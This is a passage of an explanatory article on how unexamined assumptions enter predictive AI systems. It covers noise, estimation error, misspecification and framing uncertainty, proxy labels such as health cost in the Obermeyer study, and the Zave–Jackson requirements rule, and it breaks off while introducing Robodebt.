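# Uncertainty within a model and uncertainty about whether it is the right model: how unexamined assumptions enter AI system design

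## Being unsure within a model and being unsure of the model

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown from recorded data, such as the chance of rain from air pressure or the price of a house from its size and street. There are two reasons to doubt such a rule. Its estimates may be off, because the records were few or because the world is irregular. Or the rule may answer the wrong question or leave out something that matters. Statisticians have good tools for doubt about estimates. They put a margin of error on a figure and shrink the margin by collecting more records. Doubt about the question is harder to deal with, because it can remain even when every reported error falls to zero. Whoever calculates those errors has already chosen the question and the inputs.

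The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI systems contain models fitted to data. Before fitting a model, designers choose what to predict, what information to predict it from, and what counts as success. Each of these choices rests on beliefs about people and places, and the fitting procedure does not require anyone to examine those beliefs.

### A hospital and three layers of doubt

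Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day it sends patients home, which of them will need extra care, so that a nurse can visit them. Its records don't include this need, so its analysts try to predict an outcome the records do include, an unplanned return within 30 days, from each patient's age and number of earlier admissions. They also write down that the system must give each patient a probability before discharge, and that it does well when the probabilities match what later happens. A statement like this of what a system must do, covering its inputs, outputs, objective and limits, is called a *specification*.

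The simplest model for the job is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{age} + c \times \text{earlier admissions},$$

which a fixed formula then converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the *parameters*, or weights, and training means choosing the values that best fit past records. Each choice of values gives another model. The *model class* is the set of models that the designer allows the learning procedure to choose from, here every weighted sum of those two inputs. A large neural network may have billions of parameters in place of three, and a far wider class, but it stands in the same relation to its specification.

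Some uncertainty remains even if the analysts trust this one model entirely. For example, the model might give patients aged seventy with two earlier admissions a 20 per cent chance of returning. If that figure is exactly right, about 20 in every 100 will come back, but nobody can tell which 20 from age and admissions alone. This is *noise*, the variation in outcomes that the chosen inputs cannot predict. Technical papers call it aleatoric uncertainty, and more records of the same kind do not reduce it. The 20 per cent figure is also uncertain because it is estimated from a sample. At the usual 95 per cent level, a count over 100 such patients has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way, which falls to 0.8 with 10,000 patients. *Estimation uncertainty* is how much the fitted model would change with another sample or another training run, and more records reduce it.

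The analysts may also be unsure which of several models to use. Suppose that the risk of return jumps at the third admission. A weighted sum can only rise smoothly, so its predictions will be too low just past the jump, however many records it is trained on. This error is an example of *model bias*, the systematic gap between the truth about the stated target and a model's average prediction across the samples it might have trained on. A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, can represent the jump. To choose between the two, the analysts test both on records that neither was trained on, then keep the better one or average them. More data helps as long as the models make different predictions for the patients on file. If two models differ only in their predictions for newborns, and the hospital never treats any, more of its records won't show which model is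 better.

All this assumes that the list contains a good model and that the problem is the right one. *Misspecification* means that no model under consideration matches the process that produces the data. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, write it as $p^* \notin H$, meaning that the true distribution of outcomes for given inputs, $p^*$, lies outside the set $H$ of allowed models. In one thought experiment, a model assumes bell-shaped noise, but the real noise has heavy tails, so extreme outcomes are much more common. Even infinite data would lead the learning procedure only to the best available bell curve, not to the true distribution. In another, a lane splits in two, and a model that can represent only a single bell-shaped cluster predicts the average of left and right, which sends the car between the lanes. With enough recorded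 journeys, estimation uncertainty would be close to zero even as the model made this prediction.

A wider model class can help. If each new class contains the old one, the best available model can only get closer to the truth, whereas switching to a different class may take it further away, as Kato and colleagues warn. But the best model in a wider class is harder to find with the same records. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can in principle represent any function from inputs to outcomes, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right one. Even a network that found it would have learned only $p^*$, which the specification defines as the true chance of an unplanned return, given age and earlier admissions. The network would still lack any input that nobody recorded, and it would still be predicting returns.

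*Framing uncertainty* is doubt about whether the stated problem, its variables and its assumptions are the right ones. The file records patients as not coming back whether they could not afford the journey, went to another hospital, or died at home. Flexible models will learn that pattern faithfully. To reduce this doubt, the analysts need information from outside the file, perhaps from a week with the visiting nurses or telephone calls to patients who never returned. An article in the statistics magazine Significance repeats a remark traditionally attributed to the statistician George Box, that the "big approximation" is getting from the real problem to a solvable one and the "small approximation" is solving it. The usual margins of error cover only the small approximation.

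### Where the distinction comes from

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known early distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he separated three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate the probabilities for a perfect die in advance, but has to count past cases to find the probability of a fire. A manufacturer wondering whether to enlarge his works can only make an estimate, because the decision is so unlike others that there is no class of similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Measurable risk hardly troubles a business. Champagne makers, for example, lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and treat the loss as a cost like any other.

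Later writers often cite Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty as the origin of the line between what a model captures and what it misses. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing in one period* (2021), a finance paper, is one example. This reading stretches the original somewhat, because Knight asked whether there are enough similar cases to count. A hospital with a million discharge records has plenty of similar cases, so it faces only risk in his sense, even if it is predicting the wrong thing.

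*Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) adds a third kind of error to the two that statistics students learn, which are seeing an effect that is absent and missing one that is present. The third is "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In the paper's first example, an engineer brings a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. He explains that his method cannot detect anything smaller, and asks how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from such a cut-off sample. The statistician is busy and hands him a paper on that problem. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them exceeded each size. The data were the percentages, and the 19 sizes were settings he had fixed by choosing when to measure. He discovered the mistake only because one of his results fell far outside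 the range of a table in the paper he was given. With slightly different numbers, he might have finished the calculation without noticing.

Kimball blamed such errors on clients explaining too little and statisticians asking too little. His evidence is a handful of stories, mostly from his own consulting, and he admitted that nobody could know how often the error occurs. The stories do show that competent people can make it even when their mathematics is correct.

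Schwartz and Carpenter later found the same error in public health research on homelessness, obesity and infant mortality. Researchers study why some people within a population fare worse than others when the question was why one population, or one decade, fares worse than another. These differences may have different causes. The hospital could make this error if it gives every patient the same poor discharge instructions. A model trained only on its own patients can't detect the effect of instructions that never vary, though they may explain why it has more returns than the hospital across town.

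Statisticians, meanwhile, had to work with models that were never exactly right. Box wrote in 1976 that since all models are wrong, a scientist should look for what is importantly wrong, because it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad" (quoted in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021). In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), Box observed that even a procedure developed through experience implies a model, though an unstated one, and that it is often useful to make its assumptions explicit.

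Economists who study decisions divide uncertainty into three kinds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit this division to earlier work by Lars Peter Hansen and to Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis from ETH Zürich (Formenti, 2026), gives the clearest wording. *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probability distribution. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which distribution in a set $Q$ is correct, assuming that one of them is. *Misspecification* is the possibility that the correct distribution lies outside $Q$. Decision theorists disagree about what a person should do under misspecification and whether it differs in kind from ambiguity.

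*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), a recent review for engineers and machine-learning practitioners, separates aleatory, epistemic and "frame" uncertainty. It holds that whatever a specification leaves out does not widen the error bars, because they are calculated without it. The article also discloses that a large language model generated its prose and that its theory comes largely from the literature it cites, so as evidence it adds little to Knight and Box. But its point about error bars can be checked directly in the hospital example, where the margin of 0.8 points is calculated from only the share of patients who returned and the number of patients. Neither changes when a patient falls ill and goes elsewhere.

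### What people mean by "model uncertainty"

The phrase "model uncertainty" has different meanings across these fields. In some machine-learning papers, as Kato and colleagues found, it means doubt about the fitted weights, while in others it means misspecification. Statisticians who average the predictions of several candidate models use it for uncertainty about the choice among those models. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing in one period* uses it in the broadest sense, with misspecification as the main interest. Authors also differ on whether misspecification counts as "epistemic" uncertainty, the usual machine-learning term for uncertainty that better knowledge could reduce, so readers cannot safely compare their figures.

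The word "model" also means different things to different people. The hospital's analysts treat the weighted sum as one model with three adjustable weights, but a decision theorist may count every setting of the weights as a separate model, which makes estimation uncertainty a case of ambiguity.

| The doubt, in the hospital | Plain name | In decision theory | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
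| Which 20 of these 100 patients will return? | noise | risk | aleatoric uncertainty |
| Would other records have given other weights? | estimation uncertainty | ambiguity | epistemic uncertainty, sometimes "model uncertainty" |
| Is the tree better than the weighted sum? | choice among listed models | ambiguity | part of epistemic uncertainty |
| Does any model on the list match the process? | possible misspecification | misspecification | ignored, or part of epistemic uncertainty, sometimes "model uncertainty" |
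| Is an unplanned return the right thing to predict? | framing uncertainty | settled beforehand | no standard name |

The entry is "settled beforehand" because the classical set-up that Formenti describes takes as inputs the possible states of the world and the consequences that matter, which somebody has to list first. It is safest to use the plain names and keep "model uncertainty" for quotations.

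### The border moves

The rows of that table can change. The model gives seventy-year-olds with two earlier admissions a 20 per cent chance of returning, 20 per cent of them do return, and every check on the records agrees with the model. Then a ward nurse remarks that patients who live alone seem to come back more often. The analysts add a question about this to the discharge form and, some months later, split the group by the answer.

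| Patients | Share of the group | Predicted to return | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | one third | 20% | 30% |
| Living with others | two thirds | 20% | 15% |

The two rates average out to exactly 20 per cent, which is why nothing looked wrong in the old records. Before the nurse spoke, the difference between the two groups of patients counted as noise, because none of the chosen inputs predicted it, and the suspicion that something was missing was framing uncertainty. The difference now counts as model bias of a known size. The predictions are 10 points too low for people living alone and 5 points too high for the rest, and adding whether a patient lives alone as an input removes the bias.

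How much the gap matters depends on the use. In *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, Grünwald discusses an observation by the statisticians Watson and Holmes that a wrong model can be adequate for one prediction task and grossly inadequate for another. The old hospital model is good for planning beds because it gets the total right, but it is a poor guide to whom the nurse should visit because it treats the patients most likely to come back like the others.

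Kimball described a real case of the same move. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations that gamma rays and neutrons cause, dose for dose. His neutron beam contained about 7 per cent gamma rays, so he cut the neutron doses by 7 per cent and gave a young statistician the "corrected" figures. The statistician fitted a straight line to each experiment and compared the slopes. Neither of them noticed that the gamma rays had gone from the doses but not from the organisms, whose mutations still included the ones that gamma rays had caused. Once somebody asked what the correction was, the repair was a matter of writing the contamination into the model. With $w$ for the uncorrected dose and $u$ for the proportion of mutations,

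$$u = a + b_\gamma (0.07\,w) + b_n (0.93\,w),$$

where $b_\gamma$ and $b_n$ are the effects of gamma rays and neutrons per unit of dose. The equation also gives the size of the original mistake. The first analysis used the dose $v = 0.93\,w$, and putting $w = v/0.93$ into the equation shows that its slope was really $b_n + 0.075\,b_\gamma$. It overstated the effect of neutrons by about 7.5 per cent of the effect of gamma rays, and would have gone on doing so through any number of repetitions. One question turned an invisible fault into a term with a coefficient.

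Insurers had long worked this way. Knight describes actuaries dividing their groups into smaller and smaller subgroups to make the members more alike. He argues that if people were exactly alike and in identical circumstances, either all of them would die at once or none would, and probability would not apply. He therefore called the difference between countable cases and unique ones a matter of degree.

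Hansen and Marinacci explain why treating framing uncertainty as model bias that nobody has measured yet fails as a working method. People who know precisely how a model is wrong would presumably repair it, while people who try to allow for every way it might be wrong may find that they can say little of use about the decision they face. Framing uncertainty can be converted into measured bias only if somebody names a particular fault, and even that may not be enough. If the hospital had had no way to learn who lived alone, the nurse's remark would have left the analysts with a definite suspicion but no figure for the bias.

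Doubt about whether a model predicts the right outcome is harder to turn into something measurable. Model bias is a gap between predictions and the truth about a *stated* target. If the nurses object that returning to hospital is a poor sign of needing care, the analysts cannot measure that problem as bias until someone states another target, such as a nurse's rating of each patient at a home visit two weeks after discharge. If they record both outcomes for a few hundred patients, they can count how often the two disagree, but they cannot use that count to decide which is the better measure of need.

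## Turning an aim into something a model can predict

A model's *target variable*, or label, is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. In the hospital example, the label is an unplanned return. This label is a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters, which here is the need for extra care.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three decisions that designers make at this stage: what to predict, which inputs to use, and which people or cases the predictions will cover. A lender that wants to know who is creditworthy may decide to predict missed payments. It then assumes that people who miss payments are the ones it should have refused, though some of them may have paid late once and cleared the debt in full. If it trains the model on past borrowers, it also assumes that the people it turned away would have behaved like the people it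 accepted. Such claims about people and setting are called domain assumptions, and if they are wrong, a correct prediction may not serve the lender's aim.

### From good leads to credit scores

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed these decisions from inside a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked in its data science team from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes.

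The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor or short credit histories who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they defined quality as the chance that a dealer would finance the purchase. Because dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them.

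Matching required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence those decisions. But CarCorp had scores for only about 10 per cent of its leads, and only as ranges, because American law barred it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The team planned to predict the ranges for everyone else, but then found that suppliers divided the scores differently, some using ranges such as 476–525 and others 451–500. The business analysts proposed that the model predict only whether someone's score was above or below 500, because market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval.

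| What the team tried to find | Why it moved to this | What the move assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Good leads | CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers | Dealers leave because the leads are poor |
| People whom a given dealer would finance | Everyone agreed that good leads bring business | Dealers want little else from a lead |
| People with high credit scores | Few dealers shared their decisions | Scores explain most of what dealers decide |
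| People with scores above 500 | The suppliers' ranges did not line up | One cut-off suits every dealer |

The model failed at the cut-off. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, and the data scientist's best attempts to separate them did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but he could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project. A business analyst explained to the researchers that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for a thousand, most of which no database records. His explanation was about telling one low score from another and no longer addressed what makes a lead good.

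If the model had been accurate, the project would probably have gone ahead, even though the accuracy figure would not have measured whether dealers were happier. The model would also have treated borrowers differently from the matching version. Matching gives most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats whatever prejudices dealers have shown in the past. The cut-off drops everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed, though it might also send dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer. They report that the team never openly debated the ethics of the choice, and that the available data and the cost of getting more influenced it much more. Their evidence comes from a single project, which they picked because the reformulation was easy to see there, although they noticed similar dynamics in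 other projects at the company.

### Four ways that technical choices introduce bias

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) groups the choices made in turning a human situation into a working model under four sources of bias. As a position paper, it does not estimate how common these problems are.

*Measurement bias* comes from the scale on which designers record something. Netflix once asked viewers to rate films from one to five stars and later asked only whether they liked them. A viewer who found a film passable and one who adored it may now give the same answer, and their recommendations will reflect that.

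*Modelling bias* comes from the choice of inputs and model class. It is broader than model bias as defined earlier, because it includes the information lost when a person is represented as a row of numbers. Dobbe and colleagues give no concrete case, but *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no real bearing on strokes but indicate that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

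*Label bias* comes from the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Police forces record arrests, for example, and a model that predicts arrests will also learn where officers patrol. *Optimisation bias* comes from deciding which errors matter most. When a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, one mistake sends someone to prison who would have committed no crime, and the opposite mistake releases someone dangerous. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each mistake in training.

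Label bias is particularly hard to spot from inside a project. As Passi and Barocas point out, teams usually take their test records from the same source as their training records. If the labels in both are wrong in the same way, the test cannot reveal the error.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose two groups of patients have the same need for care, 10 on some scale. In group A, each unit of need leads to one unit of spending. In group B it leads to only 0.7, perhaps because its members live far from a clinic. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives these patients a score of 10 in group A and 7 in group B, so it ranks those in group B behind a healthier member of group A whose need is 8. To score 10, someone in group B must have a need of $10/0.7 \approx 14.3$. At any given score, patients in group B therefore need 43 per cent more care than those in group A.

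More informative inputs can make the ranking worse. Suppose an earlier version of the model used only symptoms, which reveal a patient's need but not the group. If the groups are the same size, its best prediction for anyone with a need of 10 is the average cost, 8.5. That prediction is off by 1.5 for each of them, but the model ranks patients correctly because people with equal need get equal scores. Now the designers add postcodes, which reveal who belongs to which group. The error falls to zero, but the ranking is now wrong because people with equal need get different scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters under label bias, using a real case with the same structure.

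### Health cost and health need

Large American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more of a nurse's time. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access to the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, and to data on what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get.

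The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

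At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the score had almost no racial bias as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

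Both findings hold because caring for Black patients costs on average $1,801 less per year than caring for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to obstacles that affect poorer patients more, such as transport and childcare, and to relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered.

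To measure the effect of the target, the researchers trained three models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
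| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group chosen, but that group accounted for less of the spending. This matters if the programme is also meant to save money.

The abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation on the original software's scores, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. They used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, so the change from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

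The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the label, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

The new labels are proxies too. A condition enters the record only if somebody diagnoses it. Black patients in this sample had more illnesses than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count of recorded conditions may understate their need. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. The relabelled models still rely on that assumption, which could be wrong if some very sick patients are past the point where extra appointments help.

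### Testing a target before using it

Social scientists have methods for checking validity, which is whether a measure captures the idea behind it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns these methods into questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate. One of the simpler checks is whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes.

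*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that health cost would have passed conventional checks of this kind. That seems right for all patients taken together, since the top 3 per cent by predicted cost had 10.5 per cent of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times their share. The fault appears only when someone compares Black and White patients at the same score. A standard check can make that comparison, but someone has to think of it first, and the reason to do so may come from knowing how people get care, which is not in the file.

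Other researchers are trying to make the comparison with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on health-cost data. The researchers sampled 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They labelled the patients in turn by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The method can compare only outcomes that somebody has already recorded, so it can't identify new ones to collect, such as a nurse's ratings of patients at home.

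In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) extend the inquiry to generative AI, the systems that produce text and images, and catalogue 30 types of bias across old and new systems. They argue that bias has meaning only relative to some goal or reference. On that view, a team cannot test for bias until it has stated what the system is for. CarCorp's team found this hard even for something as ordinary as a sales lead.

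### Five abstraction traps

Choosing a better label helps only if the rest of the problem is sound. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues, describes five ways it may not be. Computer scientists work by abstraction, defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and his colleagues object that fairness also depends on those surroundings.

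- The *framing trap* is failing to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. The hospital's scores could be fair while its nurses, short of time, visit only the patients who live nearby.
- The *portability trap* is reusing a design in a setting with different people or customs. Courts across the United States use a risk assessment that its developers built from a small sample of defendants in Ohio.
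- The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea. A court may make equal rates of error for two groups and still be unfair to a defendant who has no way to challenge the result.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new system changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Doctors might stop looking for patients in trouble once a score promises to find them.
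- The *solutionism trap* is assuming that the best answer involves technology. The hospital might prevent more returns by rewriting its discharge instructions than by fitting any model.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often designers fall into each trap, so it is most useful as a list of mistakes to check for.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole practice of using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 news reports, papers, competition pages and other sources, found 47 possible examples, and picked eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. The table on their project page shows that all eight use a proxy.

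| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Whether to interview or hire |
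| Navigate | Dropping out of education | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whom to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was judged to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Places in a care programme |
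| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

"Against Predictive Optimization" checks each system for seven flaws, one of which is a mismatch between target and aim. Another is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may be right that two students will leave, but if one is struggling with the work and the other is moving to another city, extra tuition will help only the first. Decisions can also change outcomes, as when a higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. The other flaws are that training data come from a different population, that social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that people cannot effectively contest a decision, and that people learn to game the score. American officials rejected one proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years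 of life partly because it gave patients less reason to look after the kidneys they had.

In a 2015 economics paper, Kleinberg and colleagues had argued the opposite, that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs only a forecast, because the umbrella will not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case this simple. The health-cost software was supposed to be one, but its users treated a question about the effects of care as a question of prediction by assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most.

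Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and flaw. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, which reverses the usual burden of proof. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues instead argue that the practice fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not meet its developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

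The review has limits as evidence. More than half of the 56 marks are for partial evidence, often an inference from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. The researchers attribute this to secretive companies and a shortage of published research. That is plausible, but the size of many flaws remains unknown. They also chose the eight because they were important, so the results do not show how the other 39 would fare. They accept that low stakes change the verdict, and would not hold an advertiser predicting who wants a holiday to the same standard as a court.

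Wang's team disagrees most sharply with Obermeyer and colleagues' conclusion that label biases are fixable. It holds that technical changes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what makes the approach attractive. The 84 per cent reduction supports repair where someone has a better label and is willing to use it. It doesn't show whether care went to the people who would gain most from it. Finding that out would take an experiment or careful causal analysis, which is slower and more expensive than fitting a model to records a hospital already has.

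### Human decisions rest on proxies too

Someone has to decide who gets the nurse, with or without a model, and people use proxies too. Employers judge applicants by their schools, and a welfare office may define need by an income threshold and a number of children. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that officials often choose such categories by intuition, that interest groups lobby for their own to be included, and that hardly anyone checks whether the rules achieve their purpose. Human judgement is inconsistent and may rest on aims that nobody has stated, while a model at least has a target that critics can read and dispute.

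The doctors' choices in the health-cost study give this reply some support. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2 per cent of the people who entered the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9 per cent, so a model with a better label would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors did. But the hospital had prompted the doctors with the cost-based score, and eligibility rules also affected who could join, so the comparison does not show how the doctors would have chosen on their own.

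Wang and colleagues answer that there are better alternatives than unaided judgement. They argue that on a range of tasks, a simple formula that a clerk can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning, and that an agency could test its rules if it were willing to pay for the evaluation. Where nobody can predict success well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A study they cite on COMPAS gives some support to their point about accuracy. In it, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the software did, and a formula with two inputs was almost as accurate.

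An institution can compare these options directly. The blog post *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) summarises a longer paper with almost the same title. In the paper's view, introducing a predictive system is a change of policy, and the right comparison is with how the institution would have decided without it. The hospital would therefore compare the model's list with the one the nurses would have drawn up. It also needs to choose an outcome by which to judge the lists. If it chooses unplanned returns, it favours the model, which it trained to predict them, and the nurses' list may score worse even if it contains the patients who needed their help more.

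## Stating what a specification assumes about the world

Even a perfect list of patients helps only if nurses have time to visit, patients open the door and the visits do some good. The hospital assumes all three, but its specification covers only the inputs, the probabilities and the deadline. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a short rule for making such assumptions explicit.

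### The rule

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the rule in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood the underlying issues. They separate the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from its environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on their paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project.

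A *requirement*, $R$, is an effect in the world that people want the system to bring about. $S$ is the specification, and $K$ stands for the domain assumptions that have to be true for a machine that meets $S$ to produce that effect. The rule is

$$K, S \vdash R,$$

where the symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$ together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

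Much of the work of writing a specification is deciding whether a sentence states a fact about the world or an instruction for the software. "Each patient has one record" could be a fact about the hospital that the software may rely on, or an instruction to find and merge duplicates. If the programmers read it as a fact and the hospital meant it as an instruction, nobody merges the duplicates.

If an assumption in $K$ is false, $R$ still follows logically from $K$ and $S$, and the machine still does everything in $S$, but the required effect does not occur in the world. Adding assumptions makes $R$ easier to prove, but it also adds ways for the result to fail in practice. In the extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, and any requirement follows from them.

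Engineers do *verification* to check that a system meets its specification, and *validation* to check that it serves its intended use and its users' needs. The software engineer Barry Boehm described the difference as building the product right and building the right product. In the terms of the rule, verification means comparing the machine with $S$, while validation requires examining $R$ and therefore $K$. The terms can be confusing in machine learning, where a "validation set" is a batch of records held back for comparing models. Getting a good score on it is closer to what engineers call verification.

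The standard illustration is the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Reverse thrust and the wing panels that help slow an aircraft are dangerous in flight, so the designers wanted them to work only on the ground. The software could not directly detect whether the aircraft was on the ground, so it relied on signs such as weight on both main landing legs and fast-spinning wheels. The designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would show these signs. At Warsaw the aircraft touched down on one leg in wind and heavy rain, and the wheels slid on the water. The second leg took about nine seconds to settle, which delayed the braking. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The weather and a fast approach also contributed. The software met its specification, so more testing against that specification would not have found a fault.

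### Adapting the rule to a learned model

An engineer can list the conditions under which an aircraft may brake, but people train a model when nobody can write such a list. Designers usually specify a score for the model to reach on a set of records, so $S$ becomes a claim about an average and cannot guarantee the right result for any particular person. $K$ must therefore also include the claims that future cases will resemble the test records and that the label, which is often a proxy, stands for what matters.

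Suppose that 100 of the hospital's patients need extra care, and the analysts assume that these patients, and nobody else, will return unless someone visits them. Their specification requires a model to find 80 per cent of returns. If the assumption holds, the model finds 80 of the 100. If only 60 of them would return, a model that meets the specification is guaranteed to find only 48 ($0.8 \times 60 = 48$), though its test score is still 80 per cent. Raising the score to 100 per cent would guarantee finding 12 more, but no score on this label can guarantee finding the 40 who need care and would not return.

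With a learned model, then, the rule serves less as a proof than as a way to trace failures to $S$ or $K$. Better modelling could reach the 12 patients, who are a shortfall in $S$, but the 40 are a shortfall in $K$, so somebody has to find out about them.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to demand money from people it claimed had been overpaid benefits. The system's central step was a division, with no learned model involved, so the assumption behind it is unusually easy to see. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on how to calculate income. A law blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), quotes at length the inquiry's account of how the scheme worked.

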